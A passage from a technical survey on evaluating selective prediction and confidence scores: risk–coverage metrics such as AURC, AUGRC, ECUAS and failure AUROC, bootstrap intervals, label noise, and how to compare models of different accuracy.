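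The guarantee also assumes that calibration and future examples are drawn independently from the same source. The molecular test set has 17,556 spectra of 2,998 molecules, about six per molecule, and a model that misidentifies one spectrum of a molecule will probably misidentify others, so the effective number of examples is smaller than the formula assumes. A laboratory that measures mostly new molecules should treat the published guarantee with some caution.

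### How much a measured risk can prove

A risk at one operating point is a proportion, so it is easy to attach an interval to it. Suppose a threshold fixed beforehand accepts 500 test answers and 10 of them are wrong. The selective risk is 2%. With p for the observed proportion, n for the number of accepted answers and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

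which here runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%. It extends further above 2% than below, and unlike the simpler "plus or minus two standard errors" it stays sensible when there are very few errors or none.

The result is therefore compatible with a true risk well above 2%. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 2% would require at most 4 errors in 500 accepted answers, an observed rate of 0.8%. The sample size here is the number of accepted answers, not the size of the test set. At a coverage of 0.1, getting 500 accepted answers takes 5,000 labelled questions.

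### Putting a price on declining

The cost view suits an operator who can say how bad a declined question is compared with a wrong answer. Let an accepted error cost 1, an accepted correct answer 0, and a declined question g. (This g is a price, unrelated to the acceptance indicator gᵢ in the definition of coverage.) If a wrong answer costs a company $50 and a human review costs $10, then g = 0.2. The expected cost per question is

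selective risk × coverage + g × (1 − coverage).

The first term is the generalized risk. The table shows the cost for ordering P.

| Coverage | Cost at g = 0.2 | Cost at g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | **0.14** | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | **0.19** |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

At g = 0.2 the best coverage is 30%, and at g = 0.3 it is 70%. Raising coverage from 30% to 70% adds one error and saves four reviews, which is worthwhile once g exceeds 0.25. Above g = 0.5 the best coverage is 90%. Coverages of 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% are not best at any value of g.

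The same calculation can compare systems. At g = 0.1, P's lowest cost is 0.07, while the best policy with Q is to decline everything, at a cost of 0.10. At g = 0.2, the lowest cost is 0.14 for both. At g = 0.3, Q's lowest cost is 0.16 and P's is 0.19. As with the other operating points, these figures hold in use only if the operator chooses the threshold on held-out data.

A fixed cost and a fixed risk lead to different cut-offs for accepting answers. Franc and colleagues show that with a fixed cost g for each rejected answer, the best system accepts an answer exactly when its probability of being wrong is below g. With a cap on selective risk, the cut-off is usually higher than the cap, because safe answers offset doubtful ones. For example, if error probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.3, a 5% cap lets the system accept answers with up to a 10% chance of being wrong. An operator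 who wants a human to check every answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong should therefore set a cost of 0.05 rather than a 5% cap.

The value of g is hard to determine. Geifman and El-Yaniv doubt that anyone could name a meaningful cost for an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, so they prefer to set a target risk. Franc and colleagues see the same problem when the two costs are in different units. But any choice of threshold implies some exchange rate between errors and declined questions, and the calculation above at least makes that rate explicit. On P, an operator who chooses a coverage of 0.7 is acting as if g were between 0.25 and 0.5.

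### ECUAS: averaging over prices

If g differs between users, an evaluator can average the cost over many values of g. Estienne and colleagues proposed such an average, ECUAS ("expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems"), in May 2026 as a replacement for AURC. Each answer must come with a stated probability u of being wrong. For each g, the system accepts the answer if u is at most g and declines it otherwise. This rule requires no threshold tuning and is the best one if the stated probabilities are right.

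The evaluator then adds up the cost of the answer over all prices, with weights proportional to gⁿ⁻¹. The parameter n decides which prices count most:

- With n = 0, low prices dominate. These represent situations where declining is cheap compared with an error, and Estienne and colleagues recommend this setting for high-stakes uses.
- With n = 1, all prices have equal weight.
- With a very large n, only prices near the maximum count. Declining is then hardly ever worthwhile, and the measure approaches the ordinary error rate.

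For tasks with many possible answers, the costs range from 0 to 1 and the sum has a simple form. At n = 0, the penalty is u for a correct answer and u − ln u for a wrong one. For larger n, the penalty is uⁿ⁺¹ for a correct answer and uⁿ⁺¹ + (1 − uⁿ)(n + 1)/n for a wrong one. ECUAS is the average penalty over the test set, and lower is better.

| Stated chance of being wrong | Correct, n = 0 | Correct, n = 1 | Wrong, n = 0 | Wrong, n = 1 | Wrong, n = 128 |
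|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.40 | 1.81 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4.62 | 1.98 | 1.01 |

At n = 0 the penalty for a confident error has no upper limit, so one wrong answer with a stated probability of exactly zero makes the average infinite unless the program caps the penalty.

At n = 1, the costs simplify to u² for a correct answer and 1 + (1 − u)² for a wrong one. For these tasks, ECUAS is therefore the error rate plus the Brier score of the confidence (the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome). The published results for language models match this sum to within rounding.

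All versions are proper scoring rules, meaning that a system cannot lower its expected cost by stating probabilities other than the true ones. AURC lacks this property, which is why Estienne and colleagues object to it. If a system halves all its stated probabilities of error, the answers keep the same order, so AURC doesn't change. But a user with g = 0.2 who trusts the stated probabilities will now accept answers with up to a 40% chance of being wrong.

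Their classification experiments show how large the effect can be. They tested each classifier's scores as produced and again after recalibration, which here means fitting a simple correction to the class probabilities on labelled examples. They divided ECUAS by its value for a naive system that always outputs the class frequencies, so 1 means no better than the naive system. These are the results for two networks on CIFAR-10:

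| CIFAR-10 | AURC, as produced | AURC, recalibrated | ECUAS (n = 0), as produced | ECUAS (n = 0), recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 0.0092 | 0.0093 | 0.237 | 0.190 |
| VGG19 | 0.0075 | 0.0081 | 0.312 | 0.180 |

VGG19 is about 100 times larger than ResNet20 and badly overconfident. ECUAS at n = 0 penalizes overconfidence heavily and ranks VGG19 below ResNet20, while AURC ranks it above. On AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the raw scores of the language model GPT-2 had an ECUAS of 1.005 at n = 0, so the system was no better than the naive one for a user who relied on those scores.

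For language models, Estienne and colleagues used 455 trivia questions from TriviaQA and graded the answers partly by hand. They compared three confidence scores: the probability the model gave to the text of its answer, the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct, and a probability it stated in words. With Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the first and third had nearly the same AURC, 0.025 and 0.024, but which had the better ECUAS depended on n. At n = 0 the first did better, 0.272 against 0.462, because the stated probabilities were less well calibrated and separated right from wrong answers less well. At n = 128 the stated probabilities did better, 0.109 against 0.120, because the answers given with them contained slightly fewer errors.

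The comparison with AURC is less reliable on TriviaQA than on CIFAR-10, for two reasons. First, automatic grading by another language model changed some of the rankings. For Gemini 2.5 Pro at n = 0, the text probability ranked higher under automatic grading, but the stated probability ranked higher under manual grading. Second, at least one of the AURC values must be wrong. For Ministral-3-8B with stated probabilities, the table gives an AURC of 0.673 and an error rate of 0.231, but at that error rate even the worst possible ordering has an AURC of only about 0.57.

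### Ranking now, probabilities later

The natural reply to the objection against AURC is that ranking predictions and estimating probabilities are separate tasks. For this reason, Geifman and colleagues left calibration for later when they introduced AURC. An increasing function fitted on labelled data can turn scores into probabilities without changing their order, so bad probabilities are easier to repair than a bad ranking.

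The CIFAR-10 results support this reply. After recalibration, VGG19 has the better ECUAS as well as the better AURC. Its disadvantage at n = 0 came from miscalibration that a small correction could remove. An evaluator who relied on the raw ECUAS would have rejected the network that was better for anyone willing to recalibrate.

The two tasks are less separate for some common methods, though, such as temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's class scores by one number. This preserves the ranking of classes within one question but can change the ranking of questions by top probability, although Estienne and colleagues describe it as leaving the ranking intact. For example, a question with class probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 has a higher top probability than one with 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, but at a temperature of 0.5 the top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.63, which reverses the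 order. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually improved both the failure AUROC and the calibration of ImageNet classifiers. An evaluator should therefore recompute AURC after recalibrating with this method.

The reply also depends on somebody doing the recalibration. Estienne and colleagues concede that ECUAS may be inappropriate for a user who sets the threshold empirically and doesn't need interpretable scores. ECUAS is much better suited to a system whose developer publishes probabilities for many users, each with a different penalty for declining and no labelled data of their own. Those users can only compare the stated probability with their own g, so inaccurate probabilities can lead them to wrong decisions even if the ranking is perfect.

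## Deciding whether a difference is larger than sampling error

An evaluator computes all of these measures from a finite set of questions, and another sample from the same source would give somewhat different values. The left end of the risk–coverage curve varies most. With 1,000 questions, the selective risk at coverage 0.01 comes from ten answers, so one error among them raises it from 0 to 10%. AURC gives its largest weights to these few answers.

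The table shows what happens when the most confident answer changes from correct to wrong. The percentages are for a model with 90% accuracy, a failure AUROC of 0.67, an AURC of 0.053 and an AUGRC of 0.035.

| Effect of one changed label at rank 1 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in AURC | 0.052 (97%) | 0.0075 (14%) |
| Increase in AUGRC | 0.010 (29%) | 0.0010 (3%) |

The increases are (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)/N for AURC and 1/N for AUGRC.

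AUGRC is far less sensitive to this one label, but it is only a little more stable overall. Over repeated samples of questions, the standard error of this model's AURC is roughly 44% of its value with 100 questions and 14% with 1,000. The corresponding figures are 38% and 12% for AUGRC, and 30% and 9% for the base error rate. Most of the noise in both metrics comes from the small number of errors, since a 90% accurate model makes only about ten errors in 100 questions.

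### The population AURC and its estimators

In the 2025 paper that derives the rank weights, Zhou and colleagues define the population AURC, which a test set is supposed to estimate. It is the average true selective risk when the threshold is the confidence score of a question drawn at random from the whole population.

They then swap the order of averaging. Suppose the system first accepts an answer at population coverage c. Every threshold with a coverage u between c and 1 accepts that answer too, and divides its loss by u. Adding up these shares gives ∫ du/u from c to 1, which is −ln c, so

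population AURC = E[−ln c · ℓ].

The weight −ln c, which approximates the rank weights on a large test set, is therefore exact for the population.

A test set gives an answer's rank t but not its population coverage c. If the N questions are an independent random sample, c follows a beta distribution with mean t/(N + 1). Averaging −ln c over that distribution gives exactly 1/t + … + 1/N, so the usual plain average of selective risks has a sound statistical basis. Taking the negative logarithm of the mean coverage instead gives a second estimator with slightly smaller weights. Zhou and colleagues compare both estimators with SELE and with twice SELE. Franc and colleagues proposed SELE as a lower bound on AURC that is easier to use in training.

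| Estimator | Weight of an error at rank t | Estimate for ordering P |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1/t + … + 1/N | 0.153 |
| Logarithmic | ln((N + 1)/t) | 0.143 |
| SELE | (N − t + 1)/N | 0.110 |
| Twice SELE | 2(N − t + 1)/N | 0.220 |

SELE equals the plain-average AUGRC, so it estimates a different quantity from AURC, and a larger sample does not make the two converge. Franc and colleagues claimed that twice SELE is an upper bound on AURC. Zhou and colleagues disprove this with an example of five answers in which only the most confident is wrong. In that example, AURC is 0.457 and twice SELE is 0.400.

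The two AURC estimators are also biased, but the bias is too small to be worth correcting at any realistic test size. On average, their weights are too large for low-confidence answers and too small for high-confidence ones. With a useful confidence score, most errors have low confidence, so the plain average is slightly too high. The excess is about (r − r₀)/N, where r is the base error rate and r₀ is the selective risk at the far left of the population curve. For the 90% accurate model above, this is at most 0.001 with 100 questions, compared with a standard error of about 0.024.

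The mean squared error of the plain-average weight at rank t is 1/t² + … + 1/N². At rank 1 this is about 1.6 however large the test set is, so the weight of the most confident answer is typically off by about 1.3. At rank 50 of 100, the typical error is 0.1. Averaged over all ranks, the mean squared error shrinks roughly as (ln N)/N.

Zhou and colleagues prove that both AURC estimators converge to the population value at a rate of at least √(ln N/N). The preprint's abstract misprints the rate as √(ln N)/N, which would be much faster, but the proof and the published abstract give the correct rate. This rate is an upper bound on the error, and the logarithm may come only from the method of proof. For example, if r is the base error rate, the standard error of AURC for random scores is close to √(2r(1 − r)/N), which has no logarithm. That is about 1.4 times the standard error of the base error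 rate, so AURC needs twice as many questions for the same precision.

The experiments used VGG, ResNet and WideResNet networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two vision transformers and two Swin transformers on ImageNet, and four BERT-family language models on Amazon reviews with star ratings. Zhou and colleagues treated the AURC of the full test set as the population value, randomly split the test set into batches of 8 to 1,024 examples, and applied each estimator to every batch. The errors of both AURC estimators fell steadily as the batches grew. SELE was too low, doubling it usually gave a value that was too high, and its error sometimes grew with the batch size. With batches of 128, the two AURC estimators also had less bias across six confidence scores.

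A second experiment used the estimators as training objectives, with cross-entropy as the loss, and fine-tuned CIFAR networks for 30 epochs. SELE did about as well as the others, so an inaccurate estimate of AURC can evidently still be a good training objective. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, ordinary cross-entropy training gave an AURC of 0.0497, and all three alternatives gave 0.0447. On CIFAR-100, the plain-average weights beat SELE for five of the six networks, but only by 0.0003 to 0.0005.

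For evaluation, the plain average is the best default at every sample size. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) also uses it. The logarithmic version differs noticeably only on small sets. With random scores, it is too low by 11% for 10 answers, 2% for 100 and 0.3% for 1,000. Below a few hundred answers, the width of the interval matters more than the choice between these two formulas.

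### A paired bootstrap over questions

The bootstrap estimates sampling error by drawing new test sets from the one at hand. To compare systems A and B on the same N questions:

1. Record each system's loss and confidence score for every question.
2. Draw N questions at random with replacement, and take both systems' records for each question drawn.
3. Sort each system's drawn answers by confidence and compute the measure. For E-AURC and NAURC, recompute the ideal ordering and the base error rate from the drawn answers.
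4. Record the difference, A minus B.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 2,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences are the ends of a 95% interval.

If the interval excludes zero, the difference is larger than the choice of questions would easily explain. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026), on biometric verification, describes the same design and uses the same resampled indices for both systems to preserve the correlation between them. Testing both systems on the same questions can make the standard error of the difference much smaller. If each AURC has a standard error of 0.0074 and the two have a correlation of 0.8, the difference has a standard error of 0.0047, compared with 0.0105 for systems tested on separate sets of questions.

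The ideal ordering in step 3 has to be recomputed for each resample because Geifman and colleagues defined it by the errors the system made. With 1,000 questions and a base error rate of 0.10, the error rate in a resample will mostly lie between 0.08 and 0.12, and the ideal area between 0.003 and 0.007. Holding the ideal area fixed would count these changes in accuracy as changes in ranking quality. If A and B are two confidence scores on the same answers, the ideal area cancels from the difference in E-AURC, but the denominator of NAURC still has to be recomputed for each resample.

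Repeated questions create ties in every resample, but the order of these ties doesn't matter because copies of one answer have the same loss. Ties between different questions still need the rule for tied blocks.

A resample may also contain no errors, which leaves NAURC and failure AUROC undefined. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) discards resamples whose answers are all right or all wrong. Discarding them is fine if they are rare. With ten errors in the test set, about one resample in 20,000 has no errors, but with three, 5% of resamples have none, and the test set is too small for either measure.

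The bootstrap is least reliable at the left end of the curve because it can only repeat errors already in the test set. In Albzour and Lam's study of cervical cells, the ensemble made no errors among the most confident 72.8% of 917 pooled predictions (about 667), so every resample would show almost no risk there. But a true error rate as high as about 0.45% is compatible with 667 correct predictions in a row, and that rate would add 0.004 to the measured AURC of 0.002.

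Questions that share a source are not independent, so the evaluator should resample whole sources. Ren and Chandra (2026), in *Target-Checked Reliability Score Refinement for Video Question Answering*, tested whether a learned confidence score orders the answers of video-language models better than the probability of the chosen answer. They resampled complete videos 2,000 times, keeping each video's questions together. The learned score reduced AURC on both test sets, with intervals well above zero. On 963 held-out questions, the average reduction over three models was 16.6% (interval 12.1% to 22.6%), and on a second test of 911 questions, the reduction was 18.9% (15.4% to 22.1%).

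### Training runs and sampled answers

An interval from resampled questions applies to the particular answers the systems gave. It doesn't measure how the result would change if someone retrained the network or sampled new answers from a language model. Cochran (2026) makes this point about his own intervals in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, which reproduces a study by Zhao. Zhao found that a language model's answers are more accurate when its uncertainty falls at every step of its reasoning. Zhao's headline difference in accuracy was 21.9 percentage points on 300 problems, but three other random seeds gave 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2.

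Resampling the questions is enough to support a claim about one finished network. For a claim about a training method, the evaluator needs several runs of each method and should draw both runs and questions with replacement in each resample. Traub and colleagues averaged their measures over all training runs in every resample, so the variation between their resamples comes only from the test images. Resampling a small number of runs still understates the standard deviation between runs, by about 11% with five runs and 29% with two.

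With language models, it is usually cheaper to sample several answers to each question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this to reduce the variance, but advises against changing the sampling temperature to do so. When resampling, the evaluator has to keep all the answers to a question together. Five answers to each of 200 questions give 1,000 rows, but if the five always agree, treating the rows as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of 2.2. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, has a bootstrap that draws whole groups.

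### Cross-validation folds

In cross-validation, each fold serves once as the test set for a model trained on the others. Albzour and Lam's comparison of pooled and per-fold AURC shows that the two can differ a lot when confidence scores are on different scales in different folds. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) reports the same problem for AUROC, where pooling compares scores from different models and can badly bias the estimated area. It also reports that averaging over folds has high variance on small datasets.

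The bias can be small. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), which studies classifiers of eye movements, computed 565 estimates with both methods. The two methods' estimates differed by a median of 0.002 and at most 0.051, and 18 of the 565 intervals excluded zero under one method but not the other. But when the folds had unequal class proportions, the pooled AUROC in one task averaged 0.41 on shuffled labels instead of the expected 0.50.

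To avoid comparing scores across folds, an evaluator can average the per-fold areas and run the paired bootstrap within folds. If the folds are random samples of similar difficulty, the evaluator can instead replace each score with its percentile within its fold and then pool the folds.

Folds are also a weak basis for significance tests because their training sets overlap. In five-fold cross-validation, any two models share three quarters of their training data, so *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) warns against treating fold results as independent replicates. Albzour and Lam's paired t-test over five folds gave p = 0.028 for the difference in AURC, but they advise caution because of this overlap. They put more trust in the ensemble being better in all five folds. If the folds were independent and neither system was better, one or the other would still win all five 1 time in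 16.

### Many comparisons

Comparing 13 confidence scores in pairs takes 78 tests. If none of the scores differed, about four tests would still be significant at the 5% level. Holm's procedure controls these false positives by sorting the m p-values from smallest to largest, comparing the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The *evalci* library applies the procedure to all pairs of models, including those a user might prefer not to report.

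A bootstrap p-value is about twice the share of resamples in which the difference has the opposite sign. With 2,000 resamples, the p-value cannot be lower than about 0.001, but Holm's procedure with 78 tests requires the smallest p-value to be at most about 0.0006. The evaluator would need at least 3,120 resamples for any difference to count as significant.

Traub and colleagues also applied Holm's procedure, but to Wilcoxon tests that treat each of their 500 resamples as a separate observation. This makes small differences look far too certain. A score that is better in only 60% of resamples would easily pass this test, although the bootstrap interval for the same difference would include zero. The rankings are therefore less certain than their significance maps suggest.

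*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to more than two models with an analysis of variance. That method suits accuracy, where each question has its own score, but it does not apply directly to AURC because the weight of one answer depends on the ranks of all the others.

Each additional measure or integration rule an evaluator tries also adds comparisons. In Cochran's data, a simple entropy score had a better risk–coverage area than Zhao's signal in six or seven of eight comparisons, depending on the range of coverages included. An evaluator can avoid these extra comparisons by choosing one measure and its exact definition before seeing the results.

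### Wrong reference labels

No interval from resampling allows for wrong labels, because the resamples contain the same mistakes. Suppose each grade is flipped with probability p, regardless of the answer's confidence. The expected values are then

observed AURC = (1 − 2p) · AURC + p,
observed AUGRC = (1 − 2p) · AUGRC + p/2.

For accurate models, the added term can be larger than the true value. If two systems have true AURCs of 0.004 and 0.002, a 1% rate of wrong grades raises them to about 0.0139 and 0.0120. The second system's advantage shrinks from 50% to 14%, and the extra noise may make it undetectable. A third of the added AURC comes from the most confident tenth of answers. Real errors are rare among those answers, so most of the apparent errors may be labelling mistakes, as with the CIFAR-10 trucks.

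Random label errors also bias failure AUROC. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that they multiply its distance from 0.5 by 1 − 2p, where p is the fraction of labels that are wrong, and that more data does not remove the bias. That factor applies to a model that is right half the time. At 95% accuracy, grading 1% of answers wrongly shrinks the distance by 16% instead of 2%, because about one in six apparent errors is actually a correct answer.

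Random grading errors affect all systems in a similar way. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) describes a worse case, in which the grading errors are related to the confidence score. Some automatic graders and some confidence scores both depend on answer length, so the grader favors those scores whether or not the scores detect real errors. The worse of two scores can then appear better, no matter how many questions the test contains.

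Label errors are common enough to check for. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found them throughout popular benchmarks and revised examples from fifteen. When checking every answer is impractical, the reviewer should start with the most confident ones. The reviewer should not know which system gave an answer or how it was graded, and should check answers graded correct as well as those graded wrong. Checking only the apparent errors can only lower AURC, and the system with more of them among its most confident answers benefits most. After correcting the labels, the evaluator should apply them to both systems and repeat the whole bootstrap.

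## Comparing models of different accuracy

A paired interval can show that two systems differ on a measure, but the measure may be the wrong one if one system is more accurate than the other. Researchers disagree about which measures compare such systems fairly, partly because they have two different tasks in mind. The first is choosing which model, with its own confidence score, will serve an operator better. Base accuracy should count here, because a more accurate model leaves fewer errors to catch. The second is judging how well a confidence score separates its own model's right answers from the wrong ones, and a good measure for this task should remove the effect of base accuracy.

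### Three views of a fair comparison

Galil and colleagues wanted to compare the confidence scores of 523 ImageNet classifiers with widely different accuracies, so they looked for a measure that accuracy does not affect. Their main objection to AURC is that it can improve either because the model makes fewer errors or because the score ranks errors better, and someone designing a confidence score cannot tell which happened. They used failure AUROC instead.

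Psychologists have long studied how well people know when they are wrong using Goodman and Kruskal's γ, which equals twice the failure AUROC minus 1. According to Galil and colleagues, people's results on various tasks typically correspond to a failure AUROC between 0.6 and 0.75, while the ImageNet classifiers scored between 0.77 and 0.88. They call such comparisons somewhat unfair because the tasks differ. But a measure that includes accuracy could not support even a rough comparison, since it would mostly reflect how hard each task is.

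They also say, wrongly, that coverage at a target accuracy can "normalize" accuracy differences. A 96% accurate model with random scores meets a 95% accuracy target at full coverage, while a 90% accurate model with the ideal ordering meets it only up to a coverage of 0.90/0.95, or about 95%. This measure is for choosing a system.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, which introduced the FD-Shifts benchmark, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue that the score used to compare methods should reflect accuracy. A new scoring method often also changes which mistakes the classifier makes. Failure AUROC uses those mistakes as its labels, so each such method is in effect evaluated on a different test set. A method that damages the classifier may add errors that are easy to detect and so raise its failure AUROC. Reporting accuracy next to failure AUROC reveals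 the problem but leaves readers to weigh the two numbers themselves. Jaeger and colleagues therefore asked for one standard score that reflects both, and chose AURC.

Three of the four researchers later worked with Traub on AUGRC, which gives accuracy and ranking different weights but is still a joint measure. Even in the earlier study, the researchers used the same architecture and training procedure for all the scores they compared, with some exceptions, so accuracy changed only when the scoring method changed it.

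Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* that failure AUROCs can be compared fairly only when the underlying model is the same, and that E-AURC has the same problem. Of the measures they examined, they consider only AURC reliable for comparing different models.

### A worse model with a better failure AUROC

To support their view, Ding and colleagues trained a DenseNet image classifier on CIFAR-10 and then imagined copies of it that misclassify the m test images it had classified correctly with the least confidence. The copies keep its other predictions and all its confidence scores. A copy with a larger m is therefore never more accurate at any threshold, and is less accurate at low ones.

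| Answers changed to wrong, of 10,000 | Base accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 0.937 | 0.00438 |
| 20 | 95.1% | 0.942 | 0.00439 |
| 100 | 94.3% | 0.958 | 0.00456 |
| 300 | 92.3% | 0.981 | 0.00605 |

Failure AUROC improves as the copies get worse, while AURC worsens, as it should. (The published AUROCs of the copies are up to 0.002 higher than the construction allows, but the trend is right.) The area under the precision–recall curve, another common ranking measure, rises from 0.43 to 0.92.

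The same thing happens in ordering P, which has errors at ranks 4, 8 and 10. Its least confident correct answer is at rank 9. The table shows the effect of making that answer wrong, and of making every answer after rank 3 wrong.

| Errors at ranks | Base accuracy | Failure AUROC | E-AURC | NAURC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8, 10 (P) | 0.70 | 0.762 | 0.088 | 0.38 | 0.153 | 0.095 |
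| 4, 8, 9, 10 | 0.60 | 0.875 | 0.062 | 0.21 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| 4 to 10 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.371 | 0.245 |

The correct answer at rank 9 was below two errors, so it belonged to two wrongly ordered pairs. Changing it to an error removes those pairs and creates six new ones with the correct answers above it, all in the right order. E-AURC also improves, because the extra error adds more to the ideal area than to the observed one.

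Failure AUROC, E-AURC and NAURC are therefore the wrong measures for choosing a system here, because they rank the damaged versions above P even though P has the lowest selective risk, or ties for it, at every coverage. They are still correct for judging a score, since the score separates right from wrong answers better in the damaged versions.

Galil and colleagues replied to this example in an appendix. They first object that it is artificial, because a network that changes its answer to an image is unlikely to keep exactly the same confidence, and they did not see the effect in the real models they tested. This is a fair reason to expect extreme cases to be rare.

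They also argue that the higher failure AUROC is deserved. If enough answers become wrong, the copy's failure AUROC reaches 1, and its users can get "risk-free classification" by accepting only answers above a certain threshold. Galil and colleagues call such a copy an improved model. But users of the original model get the same risk-free answers at the same threshold. In the table, an operator who accepts the top three answers makes no errors with any of the three versions. P also has four more correct answers further down, and making them wrong has no benefit.

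### When ROC curves and risk–coverage curves agree

Ding and colleagues also proved that if two models have the same accuracy, one model's risk–coverage curve dominates the other's exactly when its ROC curve dominates the other's. One curve dominates another if it is at least as good everywhere. The ROC curve plots the share of a model's correct answers that the system accepts against the share of its wrong answers that it accepts. The theorem holds for any method of producing confidence scores, even if the two models use different methods.

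With base accuracy a, a point on the risk–coverage curve with coverage c and selective risk ρ corresponds to the ROC point with

share of wrong answers accepted = ρc/(1 − a) and share of correct answers accepted = (1 − ρ)c/a.

If two systems have the same a, the one with the lower risk at a given coverage accepts fewer wrong answers and more correct ones, so its ROC point is above and to the left of the other's. A system with lower risk at every coverage therefore has an ROC curve that is at least as high everywhere. If a system has higher risk at some coverage, its ROC point there is below and to the right of the other system's. ROC curves never fall from left to right, so the other system's curve must pass above that point, and the system with the higher risk there does not dominate.

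Ding and colleagues conclude that AURC identifies the better model just as AUROC does when accuracies are equal. That follows only if one curve dominates. When the curves cross, the theorem does not apply, and the two areas can disagree because they weight the ranks differently. Two orderings with a base accuracy of 0.70 show this:

| Errors at ranks | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
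| 1, 9, 10 (Q) | 0.667 | 0.324 | 0.115 |
| 5, 6, 7 | 0.571 | 0.197 | 0.135 |

Q has the better failure AUROC but the worse AURC. Its risk is higher at every coverage up to 0.4 and lower from 0.6 to 0.9. AURC gives more weight to the top of the ranking, where Q does badly.

The equal-accuracy condition is also essential. The ROC axes are shares of each model's own right and wrong answers, so one accepted error moves P by a third of the horizontal axis but moves the version with four errors by only a quarter. The version with four errors dominates P in ROC space, even though P dominates it in risk–coverage space.

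### What remains of AUGRC without accuracy

The rescaling that turns AURC into NAURC also works for AUGRC, which for answers that are simply right or wrong equals (1 − A)a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)². The second term is the AUGRC of the ideal ordering. A random ordering has an expected AUGRC of ½(1 − a), so the distance between the two is ½a(1 − a). Then

(AUGRC − ideal)/(random − ideal) = (1 − A)a(1 − a) / [½a(1 − a)] = 2(1 − A).

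Accuracy cancels out of the scaled AUGRC. For ordering P, the result is (0.095 − 0.045)/0.105, or 0.476, which is twice 1 − 0.762, where 0.762 is the failure AUROC. The scaled AUGRC also equals 1 − γ, where γ is the psychologists' measure. It adds no information to failure AUROC, so a separate "normalized AUGRC" is unnecessary.

Traub and colleagues want a measure to improve whenever accuracy improves and ranking quality stays the same, while Galil and colleagues want a measure that does not respond to accuracy. Each requirement suits a different task, and no single number can meet both. Suppose two models have random confidence scores, but the first is 95% accurate and the second is 70% accurate. A measure for choosing a system must rate the first model higher, because its expected risk is lower at every coverage. A measure for judging confidence scores must give both models the same value,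 because their scores are equally useless.

Joint measures such as AURC and AUGRC evaluate a whole system, including the model's accuracy, while failure AUROC evaluates only how well confidence scores rank correct predictions above errors. Much of the criticism in this dispute faults a measure designed for one of these tasks for not meeting a requirement of the other. No adjustment makes a single number suitable for both.

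### An accurate model with a poor score

The large empirical studies on this question are from 2023 and cover image classifiers of that time. Galil and colleagues used the softmax response as the confidence score for their 523 models. They compared pairs of models that had the same architecture but differed in one training choice. Distillation, in which a network is trained to imitate the outputs of another, improved failure AUROC more than any other choice they tested. Some of the imitating networks ranked their errors much better than the networks they imitated did.

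One study found no general link between a model's accuracy and how well it ranks its errors. In the DLA family of architectures, failure AUROC improved as the networks became larger and more accurate, but in the XCiT family it worsened as the networks grew.

EfficientNet-V2-XL, the accurate network whose selective accuracy never exceeded 95%, had the lowest failure AUROC of all the models. This suggested that an operator might have to accept lower accuracy to get a model whose confidence scores better separate its correct predictions from its errors.

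Cattelan and Silva asked whether the network or its score was at fault. They took 84 ImageNet classifiers, including EfficientNet-V2-XL, and replaced only the confidence score, so that every answer stayed the same. Their best method works on the raw class scores that the network produces before converting them into probabilities:

1. Subtract the average class score from each class score.
2. Divide the results by their p-norm, which is the p-th root of the sum of their absolute values raised to the power p. With a large p, the biggest values dominate this sum.
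3. Use the largest result as the confidence score.

They chose the p with the lowest AURC on 5,000 images, tested it on the other 45,000, and repeated this for ten random splits. They also tried temperature scaling, choosing the temperature either by the likelihood of the correct classes, the usual method, or by AURC. The table gives NAURC for EfficientNet-V2-XL and for VGG16, an older and less accurate network.

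| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Softmax response, temperature chosen by likelihood | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Softmax response, temperature chosen by AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Largest class score after p-norm scaling | 0.169 | 0.202 |

EfficientNet-V2-XL looks far worse than VGG16 at ranking its errors when both use the softmax response, but it is slightly better when each uses its best score. With its best score, it can keep its error rate at 2% with a coverage of 55.3%, while with the softmax response it could not do so at any coverage. ViT-B/32-SAM, which looked safer in the earlier comparison, reaches the same error rate at a coverage of only 36.2% with its ordinary score.

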